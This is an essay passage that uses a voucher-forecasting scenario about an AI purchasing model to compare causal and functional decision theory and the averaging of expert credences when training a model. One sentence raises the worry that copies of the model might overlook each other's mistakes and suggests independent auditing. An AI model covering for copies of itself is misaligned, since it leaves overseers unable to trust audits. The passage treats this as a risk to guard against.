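Suppose a developer sells a model that buys supplies for businesses, and the model will place 10,000 orders with one wholesaler. With each order, the wholesaler offers a $1,000 voucher, which the model can claim or leave. Before the model chooses, the wholesaler runs its own copy of the model to forecast the choice, and pays $3,000 into the customer's account if it expects the model to leave the voucher. The model can't see the account until it has decided, and the forecasts are right 99% of the time.

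| Trained disposition | Average per order | Total for 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the voucher | $2,970 | $29.7 million |
| Claim the voucher | $1,030 | $10.3 million |

A developer who defers to the specialists by copying their credences will lose money. A model that hedges in dollars with a credence of 0.77 in CDT claims the voucher, because 0.77 is above the threshold of 0.66 for a $3,000 prize. The wholesaler foresees this and seldom pays. If the developer instead describes the whole arrangement to a specialist who accepts CDT, the specialist will point out that the training comes before the forecast and tell the developer to build a model that leaves the voucher.

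Yudkowsky and Soares would give the same advice because FDT recommends leaving the voucher, and they would extend it to a version in which the model can see the $3,000 before it decides. Someone who prefers not to choose a theory could add a written instruction to leave this wholesaler's vouchers. The instruction would apply only to those vouchers, and every theory supports adding it before the forecasts are made. An adviser concerned with legitimacy would want the customers to know about the instruction, since the money is theirs and a few of them might prefer a certain $1,000. She might also ask whether the same training had made copies of the model more willing to overlook each other's mistakes, and recommend that something other than another copy audit the orders.

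Now suppose that the wholesaler based all its forecasts on last year's model and has already either paid the money into the accounts or withheld it. The developer is about to train this year's model and believes the forecasts will be 99% accurate for it too. The specialist changes her advice to training the model to claim the vouchers, because the new training can't affect the accounts and a model that claims the vouchers will collect an extra $10 million whatever the accounts contain. Yudkowsky and Soares still say to leave the vouchers.

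In this version, the choice of experts makes a difference. As in the earlier example with a $3,000 prize, claiming the vouchers is better at the specialists' 0.77, but leaving them is better at the 0.56 of philosophers in general. Allowing for a correlation of 0.3 between the specialists' votes lowered the probability of two-boxing to about 0.67. At that probability, claiming is better by only about $30 an order, and a slightly higher correlation would reverse the result. The developer's decision about how to train its model would therefore depend on a guess about how much decision theorists influence one another.

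It would rarely have to do so if it expected to stay in business. The wholesaler will probably base next year's forecasts on this year's model. If so, training this year's model to claim vouchers would gain $10 million now but lose about $29.4 million in payments next year, so the specialist who accepts CDT would again recommend leaving them.
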